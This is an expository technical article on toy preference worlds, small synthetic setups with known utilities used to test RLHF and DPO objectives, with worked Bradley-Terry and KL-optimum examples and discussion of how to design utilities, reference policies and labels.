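# Toy preference worlds: testing alignment objectives on small synthetic prompts, responses and labels

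## What a toy preference world is

A toy preference world is a small artificial setting for testing methods that train language models on preferences. It contains a few prompts, a few possible responses, a table of numbers that defines how good each response is, and a set of pairwise comparisons generated from that table. Researchers train a model on the comparisons alone, then check the result against the table.

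The methods come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has only learned to continue text and imitate demonstrations can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers, so developers add another stage of training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they pick. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset in which somebody asked two models who the president of South Africa was. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, while the other named Jacob Zuma.

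The training method gets only that information. Nobody recorded how much better the winning answer was, or whether the advice at the end helped or hurt it. The choice presumably reflects some underlying score, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says "we do not have access to".

Nobody knows the true worth of every response a real language model can give, so a bad result is hard to diagnose. The objective (the formula that training is meant to maximise or minimise) may be wrong even in principle. The objective may be fine but the data inadequate, because there were too few comparisons or they covered the wrong responses. Or the optimiser may not have reached the objective's best point, perhaps because of a badly chosen learning rate. All three problems look the same from outside because each appears as a lower score on some benchmark, which is only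 a proxy for what people want.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried to separate the effects of the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts by varying each in turn on TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Average benchmark scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets of very different sizes when the algorithm was fixed, while changing the algorithm on fixed data moved the average by 0.7 points. Anyone who changes both at once can easily attribute the result to the wrong one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, then retuned a family of competing objectives under one protocol, trying at least six settings of the main strength parameter and four learning rates in each scenario. Many of the advantages reported in earlier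 papers disappeared after this retuning.

Ruling out one explanation this way takes a lot of computing and still leaves the true utilities unknown. In a toy world, the researcher sets those utilities as part of the design.

### Prompts, responses, policies and labels

A prompt $x$ is an input and a response $y$ is a possible output. In a toy world, both can be bare indices, such as "prompt 3" and "response 7", rather than text, because the mathematics doesn't depend on their content.

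The utility $u(x, y)$ is the hidden number that measures how good response $y$ truly is for prompt $x$. Much of the literature, including *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), calls it the ground-truth reward, but it helps to keep the word "reward" for the estimate of utility that a model learns from data.

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands in for the language model and gives each response $y$ a probability for each prompt $x$. A real model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens. In a toy world, the policy for each prompt is a row of numbers that add up to one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training. For a language model, this is usually the version already trained on demonstrations.

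A label records one comparison: a prompt, the response that won (the chosen response, $y_w$) and the response that lost (the rejected response, $y_l$).

One more quantity is necessary, because preference training normally tries to improve the policy without moving it too far. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

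It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two policies changes the answer.)

A world with one prompt and three responses is small enough to work through every formula by hand. Call the responses A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and let the reference policy be uniform, giving each response probability 1/3. A policy's KL divergence from the reference then ranges from 0, if it still picks uniformly, to log 3 (about 1.099), if it always gives the same response, such as A.

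The labels need a rule that turns utilities into winners. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a choice model from 1952, in which the better response wins more often but not always:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{u(x,y)}}{e^{u(x,y)} + e^{u(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(u(x,y) - u(x,y')\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. B also beats C with probability 0.731, because their utilities also differ by 1. B therefore wins about 27 of every 100 comparisons with A, even though it is the worse response. The utilities contain no noise, but the labels do, and nothing in a single win for B shows that the label is wrong.

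The formula depends only on differences between utilities. Adding 10 to all three utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of labels can reveal their overall level. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, mistakenly infer from this that the reward is "scale-free". Scaling the utilities does change the probabilities. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, A would beat B with probability 0.881.

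### The best policy, worked out exactly

What should a policy do, given the utilities? "Always answer A" is the obvious reply, but it is not the standard target. RLHF asks for high utility minus a charge for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, u(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With several prompts, we average this quantity over them. β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near the reference, so a small β allows larger departures. With real models the reward is an estimate, and as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which that estimate is accurate. It also keeps some variety in the answers.

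The solution has a closed form. Take the reference policy, multiply each probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here is why this policy wins. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the log ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive for a response that the best policy has raised and negative for one that it has lowered. Take logarithms of the closed form and solve for the utility:

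$$u(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Now put this expression for $u$ into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This is the known optimum, and for three responses it can be computed with a pocket calculator.

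| Response | Utility | Reference | $e^{u/\beta}$ at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 1 | $e^{u/\beta}$ at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 54.598 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 7.389 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.016 |

Halving β makes the policy favor A considerably more, though C still has a nonzero probability. The optimal policy approaches always choosing A as β shrinks towards zero, and approaches the reference policy as β grows.

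The known optimum depends on β, and putting more probability on A doesn't always improve the score. At β = 1, the optimum has an expected utility of 1.575 and a KL divergence of 0.266, so it scores 1.309. The unchanged reference policy scores 1.000. A policy that always answers A has the full utility of 2, but its KL divergence of 1.099 reduces its score to 0.901, which is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.5, the same policy scores 1.451, much closer to the optimum's 1.522 and well above the reference.

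The closed form also holds for language models, but there $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. In the world of A, B and C, the sum has only three terms and is easy to compute exactly, which is where most of the value of toy worlds comes from.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Reward-model-based RLHF approaches the optimum in two steps. First, it fits a reward model $r$ to the labels by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which chooses the rewards under which the observed winners were most probable. Then it trains the policy on the penalised objective above, with $r$ in place of $u$. For language models, the second step typically uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), because nobody can evaluate the closed form directly. In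 a toy world, one can skip PPO and plug the fitted rewards into the closed form.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues got there by starting from the expression for $u$ in the last subsection. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two utilities for the same prompt, so when one substitutes that expression, the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and drops out:

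$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho^*(y_w) - \rho^*(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

The utilities are gone. The chance of each label now depends only on the best policy and the reference. So replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for its log ratio to the reference, and choose θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Written as a quantity to minimise, that is the DPO loss:

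$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over labels. The quantity $\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)$ has the role that the reward had before, so *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* calls it the "surrogate reward".

At β = 1, the known optimum raises the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.665, a log ratio of 0.691, and lowers that of B from 0.333 to 0.245, a log ratio of −0.309. The difference is 1.000, and σ(1) is 0.731, which equals the rate at which A beats B. At the start of training, both log ratios are zero, the implied chance that A beats B is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693 per label. At the optimum, the average loss on A-against-B labels falls to 0.582. If the difference grows to 2, the loss rises back to 0.665, because the loss increases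 more on the 27% of labels that B wins than it decreases on the labels that A wins.

In this world, then, DPO and reward-model-based RLHF have the same target policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, each set of rewards corresponds to exactly one policy, ignoring any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. The proof concerns what the formulas can represent, and it doesn't guarantee that both methods will learn the same policy from a finite set of labels. Most of the interesting toy experiments study this difference between what the formulas can represent and what the methods learn. The same caveat applies to the many variants of DPO, such as IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

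### The five parts of any such world

The published worlds differ a good deal in size and style, but to build one, researchers have to settle the same five things.

1. The spaces, meaning which prompts and responses exist. *3D-Properties* (2024) has 4 prompts and 10 responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used 8 of each.
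2. The utilities. One can write them by hand, as with 2, 1 and 0, or draw them at random. The researchers behind *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) drew the parameters of their true reward functions from a normal distribution, and later used those functions to recover the optimal policy for comparison.
3. The reference policy. Uniform is simplest. For *3D-Properties* the researchers instead assigned the starting probabilities by hand and trained their small model to reproduce them, as a substitute for pretraining and fine-tuning.
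4. The labelling rule, which covers both the choice of pairs and the choice of winners. The procedure in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) is the textbook case: sample pairs from some distribution, let Bradley-Terry pick each winner, then minimise the DPO loss on the result.
5. The learner: the form of the policy, the loss, β and the optimiser. The plainest form is a tabular policy, which has one free number (a logit) for every prompt-response pair, so that a change to one prompt cannot leak into another.

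In a toy world, it is fairly straightforward to diagnose why a trained policy misses the known optimum, which is hard to do with a real model. One can remove sampling error by weighting every possible label by its exact Bradley-Terry probability, which is equivalent to having infinitely many labels. One can also rule out incomplete optimisation by training until the loss stops falling, which is easy with only three logits. If the policy still misses the optimum, the likely cause is the objective, or a mismatch between the objective and the labelling rule.

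This works only if the other parts stay fixed, which can be hard to arrange. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* studies a policy that must also meet a minimum level on a second reward. The paper compares several reference policies to see how much the coverage of the data matters, but each new reference policy required recalibrating the minimum. The comparison therefore changes the problem as well as the coverage and, as the paper acknowledges, cannot isolate the effect of either.

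Toy worlds are easy to confuse with preference data that a large model writes or labels, which is also called "synthetic". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most popular datasets for DPO-like methods now come from a frontier model that rates other models' outputs. This saves money on human labellers, but the judge is biased (Lambert mentions biases toward long answers and answers like its own), and there is no table of true utilities to check it against. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, came closer to a toy world. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs by always preferring the higher-scoring response, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. This setup provides a true score for any generated response. But the responses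 are free text, and there are far too many to list, so nobody can sum over them to compute $Z(x)$ or write down the policy that training should have reached.

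## Designing the prompts, responses and utilities

The utility table limits which mistakes a toy world can expose. If the table marks only the best response to each prompt, a researcher can check whether training found that response, but not whether training ranked the second-best response above the worst. Before choosing the utilities, it helps to know which properties of the numbers matter.

### What the numbers mean

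Label probabilities depend only on utility differences within a prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's utilities doesn't change them. Suppose one prompt has utilities (2, 1, 0) and another has (102, 101, 100). Both give the same label probabilities, even though every answer to the second prompt has a much higher utility than any answer to the first. The known optimum is also the same for both, because the constant multiplies every $e^{u/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

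Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use this freedom to subtract 1 from each utility halfway through a proof, replacing (2, 3, 1) with (1, 2, 0). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove it by requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero, so that an estimator has a single right answer. They add that their theory extends to comparisons between answers to different prompts. Those labels would depend on the differences between the prompts' constants, so only one overall constant would stay free.

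Rescaling the utilities changes how noisy the labels are, and therefore how much data a learner needs. Dividing utilities of (2, 1, 0) by ten keeps their order but cuts A's chance of beating B from 0.731 to 0.525. A learner needs about 19 comparisons at the first rate, and about 1,600 at the second, for A's share of wins to be two standard errors above one half. Zhu and colleagues note that one can divide all the utilities by a temperature, which they set to 1.

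The scale of the utilities also interacts with β, because the known optimum depends only on the ratio $u/\beta$. Dividing the utilities and β by ten leaves the target policy unchanged but makes the labels much noisier. Readers therefore need to know the utilities to interpret a value such as β = 0.1 in a toy experiment. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses β = 5 in one of its synthetic problems and β = 1 in the rest, "to better illustrate the performance differences". This is reasonable in a demonstration, but the size of the difference then depends partly on the chosen β.

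### Fixing only the best response

The simplest table has a 1 for the best response to each prompt and a 0 everywhere else, with the ones along the diagonal:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Xu et al. and *3D-Properties* both put the best responses on the diagonal. Xu et al. draw preference pairs at random, subject to that constraint, while the annotator in *3D-Properties* always picks the diagonal response.

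Placing the ones on the diagonal gives each prompt a different best response, so a policy has to use the prompt to do well. If the ones were all in the first column, a policy could pass by always giving response 1. A policy that ignores the prompt has the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in every row, so with the diagonal its average probability of giving the best response is $(p_1 + \dots + p_n)/n$, which is at most $1/n$. With eight prompts, any average above 0.125 proves that the policy uses the prompt. A well-trained policy is also easy to recognize because its probabilities form a bright diagonal when plotted as a grid.

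The bound of $1/n$ is a better baseline than the starting value. In *3D-Properties* there are four prompts, and responses 5 to 8 serve only as rejected responses. Each of the best responses starts with probability 0.12. A policy could double that to nearly 0.25 by learning to avoid responses 5 to 8, without distinguishing between the prompts.

Neither paper ranks the off-diagonal responses, and such a ranking isn't necessary for either paper's purposes. But computing Bradley-Terry probabilities, or the optimum for a given β, requires numerical utilities. The zeros and ones in the table above are the crudest way to supply them, since they treat all wrong answers as equally wrong.

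A more serious limit comes from how these worlds represent prompts. In both papers, the policy's input is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the prompt, so prompt 3 of 8 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Any two such vectors differ in exactly two positions, so every prompt is equally far from every other. Real prompts can resemble each other, as questions about the capitals of France and Spain do, and a language model can use the resemblance. If a researcher leaves one-hot prompt 8 out of training, labels on the other seven contain no information about which response suits it, however many labels there are. The policy's performance on prompt 8 is then not evidence for or against the objective, so a diagonal world with one-hot prompts cannot test success on new prompts. It can still test what happens to *responses* that the comparisons leave out, which is its purpose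 in both papers.

### Graded utilities

Graded utilities put the remaining responses in order. One can do this and keep the advantage of the diagonal by rotating the same three numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each response has an average utility of 1 over the three prompts, so every policy that ignores the prompt has an expected utility of 1.

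With grades, a researcher can ask whether the policy has the whole order right and whether its log ratios match the sizes of the gaps. Some failures appear only with grades. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with a single prompt and three responses whose utilities, after the shift, are those of A, B and C. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

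$$\text{A}: e^{-\theta}, \qquad \text{B}: e^{\theta}, \qquad \text{C}: 1.$$

The reference policy is the uniform policy at θ = 0. Raising θ makes B more likely and A less likely, and lowering θ does the opposite. C's probability always lies between those of A and B, so no value of θ ranks the responses in their true order of A, then B, then C.

Suppose now that the data contain 100 comparisons of B with C for each comparison of A with B and each comparison of A with C, with winners in exact Bradley-Terry proportions. The DPO loss then depends mostly on how well the model fits B's 73% win rate over C. The model can fit that rate only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of A, the best response. The results at β = 1 are as follows.

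| Policy | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| One-parameter, DPO, mostly B against C | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.257 | 0.85 |
| One-parameter, DPO, equal counts | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| One-parameter, best for the penalised objective | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 |
| Tabular, known optimum | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 |

Here DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labels for every pair. Changing only the counts reverses the result. A tabular policy would reach the last row with either set of counts, because it can fit all three win rates at once.

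The fourth row shows what reward-model-based RLHF would reach with the same one-parameter policy if it had learned the utilities accurately. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this method cannot reduce expected utility, whatever the form of the policy. The reference has no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the penalised objective must have higher expected utility to offset its own penalty.

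The reversal depends on the grades. If A had utility 1 and the other two had 0, comparisons of B with C would be 50/50 and would not lead DPO to raise θ. With the same lopsided counts, A would end at 0.342, very slightly above its starting value.

### Utilities linear in features

To test new prompts, the prompts need something in common. The standard way to provide it is to describe each prompt-response pair by a few numbers, called features, and to make the utility a weighted sum of them:

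$$u(x, y) = w_1 \phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_d\, \phi_d(x,y)$$

Zhu and colleagues develop their theory for rewards of this form. They explain that for a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

For example, let $d$ be the amount of detail in a response (2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C) and let $t$ describe how much detail the prompt calls for. If the features are $d$ and $t \cdot d$, with true weights of −1 and 1, then the utility is $u = d\,(t - 1)$.

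| Prompt | $t$ | A | B | C | Labels available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | no |

A beats B 73.1% of the time on the first prompt and 88.1% on the second, which correspond to utility gaps of 1 and 2. This gives $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 3w_2 = 2$, and the only solution is the true pair of weights. These weights imply that C is the best response to the third prompt, although it was the worst response to both labelled prompts. A learner that had learned only "more detail wins" would fail on the third prompt. A learner that used only the order of the responses would also fail, because weights of 1 and 0 also put A first on both labelled prompts. The win rates distinguish those weights from the true ones, which is another reason the scale of the utilities matters.

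The second feature is essential. If the features described only the response, the same response would be best for every prompt, as with the column of ones.

Prompts without preference labels are also useful when the reward model can generalize across prompts. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* compares DPO with reward-model-based methods on synthetic problems, and the method that did best also trains the policy on additional, unlabeled prompts. This experiment would be pointless in a one-hot tabular world, because the reward model would have learned nothing about the added prompts.

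The weak point of this design is that somebody has to choose the features. The test is easy if the learner gets the same features that generated the utilities, and language models aren't guaranteed to have the features that determine the utilities. A harder version would generate utilities from three features and give the learner only two of them.

### Utilities drawn at random

A result from one handwritten table may not hold for others. Drawing many tables from a stated distribution guards against this. For example, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from rankings of four or nine responses, drawing both the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian. Because they knew the true weights, they could measure the estimation error directly. The error was smaller when the estimator used each ranking whole than when it split the ranking into pairs.

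Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe a random design with unusual care in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that chooses two options to compare, observes which wins, and uses the result to choose the next pair. They wanted algorithms that make the same sequence of comparisons when rerun with the same internal random numbers but fresh, noisy outcomes. Their design has no prompt, which is equivalent to having just one.

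Each of their worlds has five options. The best has utility 0, and each of the other four has utility −Δ, with its own gap Δ drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 2.5. Bradley-Terry then picks the winners. One possible draw looks like this:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Chance that option 3 beats it | 0.769 | 0.622 | – | 0.891 | 0.711 |

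The limits on Δ keep the best option's chance of winning between 0.574 and 0.924, so near-ties for first place never occur, though two of the weaker options can be almost equal. Deb and colleagues also shuffled the option labels at random. Without shuffling, the best option would always be number 1, and an algorithm that broke ties in favour of low numbers would gain an unfair advantage. The diagonal serves the same purpose in a world with several prompts.

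The researchers generated 12 worlds for tuning and 30 others for testing. Each algorithm has a constant that sets the width of its confidence intervals. They tried 25 to 28 values of this constant, with 100 pairs of runs per value on every tuning world, then ran 200 more pairs per world for the most promising values. For the replicable algorithms, a value qualified only if a conservative lower bound on how often paired runs agreed reached the target, both for that value and for every larger one tested. Among the qualifying values that also eliminated at least one option on average, they picked the one with the lowest regret, which measures how far the compared options fell short of the best. They tuned the older baseline on regret alone, which seems fair because it wasn't designed to be replicable.

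The final test used 200 new pairs of runs on each of the 30 test worlds, or 6,000 pairs in total. Deb and colleagues computed their standard errors across the 30 worlds because the 200 pairs on each world share its utilities, and treating them as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. Both new algorithms exceeded the 80% agreement target on average, while no pair of baseline runs agreed to the end.

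Most of this carries over to preference training, with β and the learning rate in place of the confidence constant. Someone who tunes β on a handful of tables and reports results on those same tables can't tell a good objective from a lucky setting. The retuning by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggests that this is a real danger. But random draws can't test cases that the distribution excludes. Every Bradley-Terry table satisfies the ordering assumptions behind the guarantees for these algorithms, so in theory they should succeed in all 30 tests. Each draw also has a single utility table, which rules out annotators who want different things.

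### What the policy shares between prompts

The form of the policy determines what a label for one prompt does to the others.

| Policy | Adjustable numbers | Effect of a label on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | One logit for every prompt-response pair | None |
| Log-linear | One weight per feature | Changes every prompt where the feature distinguishes the responses |
| Small neural network, one-hot prompts | Separate first-layer weights for each prompt, shared later layers | Can change every prompt, regardless of any resemblance |

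*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* uses a tabular policy for a problem with 10 responses and a log-linear policy for a problem with 50 responses whose prompts are points in the plane. A log-linear policy computes its logits as a weighted sum of features. If the utilities are linear in the same features and the reference policy is also log-linear in them, then so is the known optimum, and the policy can represent it. Zhu and colleagues treat the single-prompt table as a special case in which each response has its own feature.

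Xu et al. and *3D-Properties* use small neural networks. A one-hot prompt selects its own column of first-layer weights, but all prompts share the later layers. A label that raises the probability of response 1 for prompt 1 therefore also changes its probability for prompt 2, where it is wrong. The size of this change depends partly on the random starting weights. When such a network drifts towards a bad response, the cause may be the loss or the shared layers. Repeating the run with a tabular policy on the same labels helps tell these apart, because any drift that remains cannot come from sharing between prompts.

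*3D-Properties* argues that the probability of chosen responses can fall during DPO training partly because chosen and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns. The responses in its toy world are indices with no tokens, so the experiment cannot test that part of the explanation.

Tabular policies and policies that share parameters are both useful in a toy world. Gopalan and colleagues stress that DPO's derivation assumes a tabular policy, whereas a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs. A tabular policy tests the objective under the assumption used in its proof. Sharing parameters tests whether the result still holds when that assumption fails, and the one-parameter example suggests that it may not.

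### Choosing the reference policy

A uniform reference policy, which gives every response the same probability, is convenient, but it makes the reference terms in the DPO loss cancel. Only the difference between the policy's own log probabilities of the two responses remains. DPO then has the same loss as a variant that omits the reference, so the two can't be compared experimentally in that world. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* avoids this problem by drawing the reference policy's logits at random for its synthetic problems.

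The optimal policy also depends on the reference policy. Suppose that A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 as before, but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, so B is the most probable response. An evaluation that checks only whether the most probable response has the highest utility would count this policy as a failure, even though it maximizes the objective.

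*3D-Properties* varies the starting probabilities as part of the experiment. It first sets all eight chosen and rejected responses to 0.12, which leaves 0.02 for each of the two unseen ones. A probability of 0.12 represents a response that the model would plausibly have produced itself, and 0.02 represents one that came from elsewhere, such as another model. The paper then uses four versions of the world with different starting values to imitate these two kinds of data. Since the optimum multiplies the reference probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, a response that starts at 0.02 needs a utility advantage of β log 6, or about 1.79β, to become as probable as one that starts at 0.12. Changing the starting values therefore changes the known optimum as well as the training path, so a fair comparison between the versions requires computing a new optimum for each.

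## Generating the pairwise labels

The method used to turn a utility table into winners and losers limits what a learner can recover. Depending on the method, the labels contain enough information to work out every gap between utilities, or only their order.

### From two utilities to one label

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a prompt $x$.
2. Draw two different responses, $y$ and $y'$.
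3. Compute the Bradley-Terry probability $p = \sigma(u(x,y) - u(x,y'))$ that $y$ wins.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below $p$, then $y$ wins. Otherwise $y'$ wins.
5. Store the prompt, the winner (as the chosen response) and the loser (as the rejected response). Leave out the utilities and $p$.

Suppose step 2 produces A and B, with utilities 2 and 1, so $p$ is 0.731. If the random number is 0.80, B wins, and the stored record is "chosen B, rejected A".

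Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same procedure and add that the two responses need not be independent or come from the same kind of source. Often both are drawn independently from one policy, so some pairs contain the same response twice and have to be redrawn. This happens a third of the time with a uniform policy over A, B and C, and 77% of the time with the optimal policy for β = 0.5, which gives A a probability of 0.867. In that case, fewer than 2 in 100 of the remaining pairs compare B with C.

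Step 5 keeps the test fair. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train transformers to adapt to new decision tasks from comparisons alone. They use a hidden reward to generate the labels and evaluate the model, but the model never observes it. One of their baselines receives the optimal action during pretraining, so, as they note, it doesn't learn purely from preferences.

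### Sampled labels, soft labels and ideal annotators

The random draw in step 4 is optional. One can keep $p$ itself as a "soft label" and give the learner both possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a comparison of A with B, the DPO loss is then

$$-\,p \log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-d), \qquad d = \beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(A) - \rho_\theta(B)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives $d = 1$, the true gap. With sampled labels, A's observed share of wins replaces $p$. The estimate of $d$ has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000, so a learner that fits 100 labels perfectly could easily estimate the gap as 0.8 or 1.2.

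An ideal annotator always picks the better response, so $p = 1$. The labels then contain only the order of the utilities, so utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (200, 1, 0) produce the same data.

Papers don't always label pairs by the rule their theory assumes. *3D-Properties* bases its theory on Bradley-Terry, but its toy experiment uses an ideal annotator and takes a random other response from the same training batch as the rejected one. Bradley-Terry produces such labels reliably only when the utility gaps are very large. The experiment is mostly about how probabilities move during training, so the mismatch doesn't invalidate it, but no finite utilities correspond to these labels, so we can't use them to compute the policy that DPO should reach.

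The same experiment runs for 500 epochs (passes through the data), whereas the paper notes that developers typically train a language model with DPO for one. Reusing an old label is as good as asking again only if the annotator is ideal. With a noisy annotator, fresh draws would gradually show that A wins 73% of the time, while 500 passes over a single stored win for B would make the learner more confident in a mistake. A description of a noisy toy world should therefore specify whether the labels are redrawn.

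Xu and colleagues also assume Bradley-Terry in their preliminaries. They describe the data for their 8-by-8 world as covering a limited number of pairs for each prompt, but don't specify whether the best response ever loses or how they picked the winner between two off-diagonal responses. Anyone repeating the experiment from this description has to guess both details.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, treat the two rules separately. Their method, EARS, learns a reward function from comparisons of imagined outcomes. For Bradley-Terry labels, they minimise the usual logistic loss. For noiseless labels, they use a linear program to find feature weights under which each preferred outcome scores higher by at least a small margin. Noiseless labels don't determine the scale of the weights, so they fix it by convention,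 keeping each weight between −1 and 1 and then normalising. They suggest that the noiseless rule may suit labels from a language model better than Bradley-Terry, which statisticians developed to describe people.

### Noise as a temperature

Between the ideal annotator and a coin toss there is a continuous range. To move along it, divide the utility gap by a temperature $T$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y) - u(x,y')}{T}\right)$$

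A beats B 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 62% at $T = 2$, and 88% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the annotator becomes ideal.

The temperature $T$ affects the labels in the same way as rescaling the utilities, but the table used for scoring stays the same. DPO can learn only $u/T$ from the labels, so it moves toward the known optimum for $\beta T$ instead of $\beta$. If $T = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a tabular policy with unlimited labels ends at the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$. It scores 1.193 on the true objective at $\beta = 1$, where the best possible score is 1.309. A researcher who had forgotten about the temperature would blame DPO for this difference, but training with $\beta = 2$ removes it.

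Temperature also makes it hard to compare worlds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use three simulators (pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic) with two true reward functions each. In the insulin simulator, a patient's death lowers the reward by $10^{13}$ points, while one of the traffic rewards is the average speed of the vehicles. Unscaled Bradley-Terry labels could be practically noiseless in one task and close to random in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fit a stand-in for each reward to reproduce its ranking, and rescale the stand-in until the mean Bradley-Terry preference probability over a set of evaluation runs is 0.9. This must be the probability that the better run is preferred, since the two probabilities in a comparison always average one half.

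In the world of A, B and C, the better response wins 78% of the time on average if all three pairs are equally common. Multiplying the utilities by 1.84, which is equivalent to using a temperature of about 0.54, raises this average to 90%. A then beats B 86% of the time and C 97.5% of the time.

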